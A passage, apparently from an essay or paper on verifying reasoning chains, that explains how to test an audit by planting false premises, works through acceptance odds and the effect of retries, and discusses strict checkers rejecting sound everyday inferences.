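1. Collect steps whose missing premise appears in a source, such as invoices with their contracts.
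2. For some of them, replace the true premise with a false one that still makes the step pass, such as "30 days" where the contract gives 60.
3. Run the full audit, including any retries, without revealing which premises are false.
4. Count how many true and how many false premises it accepts, separately for each kind of error.

For the second step, the false premise must still support the reasoning step. Otherwise the solver would reject it and the later checks would go untested. Singh and colleagues faced a similar problem when they planted errors in translations. They flipped comparisons, changed constants and reversed implications, then kept only the errors that changed the meaning but not the solver's verdict. They also found that 298 of their 950 test items repeated problem texts from the training data, which shows how easily test items leak into training. On the other 652, their trained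 judge scored slightly lower, 0.955 instead of 0.961.

Suppose an audit accepts 90% of true premises and 15% of false ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a premise is true by 90/15 = 6. If 80% of proposed premises are true, the odds rise from 4:1 to 24:1, so 96% of accepted premises are true. If only half of the proposed premises are true, 86% of the accepted ones are. An experimenter therefore also needs to know how often the generator proposes false premises in ordinary use, which they can't learn from planted errors.

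Retries quickly weaken the audit. If the checker may try four times and the outcomes are independent, a false premise passes 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴). Nearly every true premise also passes, so acceptance only about doubles the odds that a premise is true.

A small test can also make an audit look more reliable than it is. If an audit rejects all 60 planted errors, its true acceptance rate for such errors could still be about 5%. *Audit-of-Understanding* allows for this kind of uncertainty by giving its validator separate error rates for accepting bad premises and rejecting good ones.

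### Does strict auditing reject sound reasoning?

People often rely on unstated knowledge, so a checker that requires a proof for everything will reject much of what they say. Canoğlu and Qara's prover rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single if-then rule, but 21.5% of those that combined several inferences and 28.7% of those that rephrased a statement. Few readers would object to one of the rejected steps, which inferred from "Beijing is located in Northern China" that Beijing is not in southern China.

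Sometimes a checker rejects a step only because a citation is missing. Wu and colleagues describe a solution that derived a conclusion from two facts but did not cite the rule connecting them. The LLM judges passed the step, but the solver-based checker rejected it. The problem stated the rule, so an auditor could trace it to the question, add it to the citation and pass the step.

When a step relies on common knowledge, a checker can mark it "valid given A", where A is the missing premise, instead of having to pass or reject it. The Beijing step is valid given that no city is in both northern and southern China, which a reader can accept at a glance. But a long chain may need dozens of such premises, and a reader who has approved 30 obvious ones may approve the one about the payment term without thinking.

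An auditor could keep a list of background facts that nobody needs to review again. Deciding what belongs on it is difficult, because a model may describe a guess as common knowledge or an accepted convention. One test is whether a premise has serious rivals. "Subway is a restaurant" has none when the subject is restaurants. A 30-day payment term has several, since terms of 14, 45 and 60 days are also plausible, so the auditor should still review it, however customary it is.

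Other everyday arguments fail the audit because their conclusions are too strong. One example is "John lives in Chelsea, so he is rich." If the auditor weakens the conclusion to "John is probably rich", they can check whether most people in Chelsea are rich and whether anything known about John makes him an exception.

Strict checking also takes effort, and how much is justified depends on how the conclusion will be used. A reviewer may reasonably skip the contract for a polite payment reminder, since a mistake would require only an apology. Someone should read it before the firm charges interest or goes to court.
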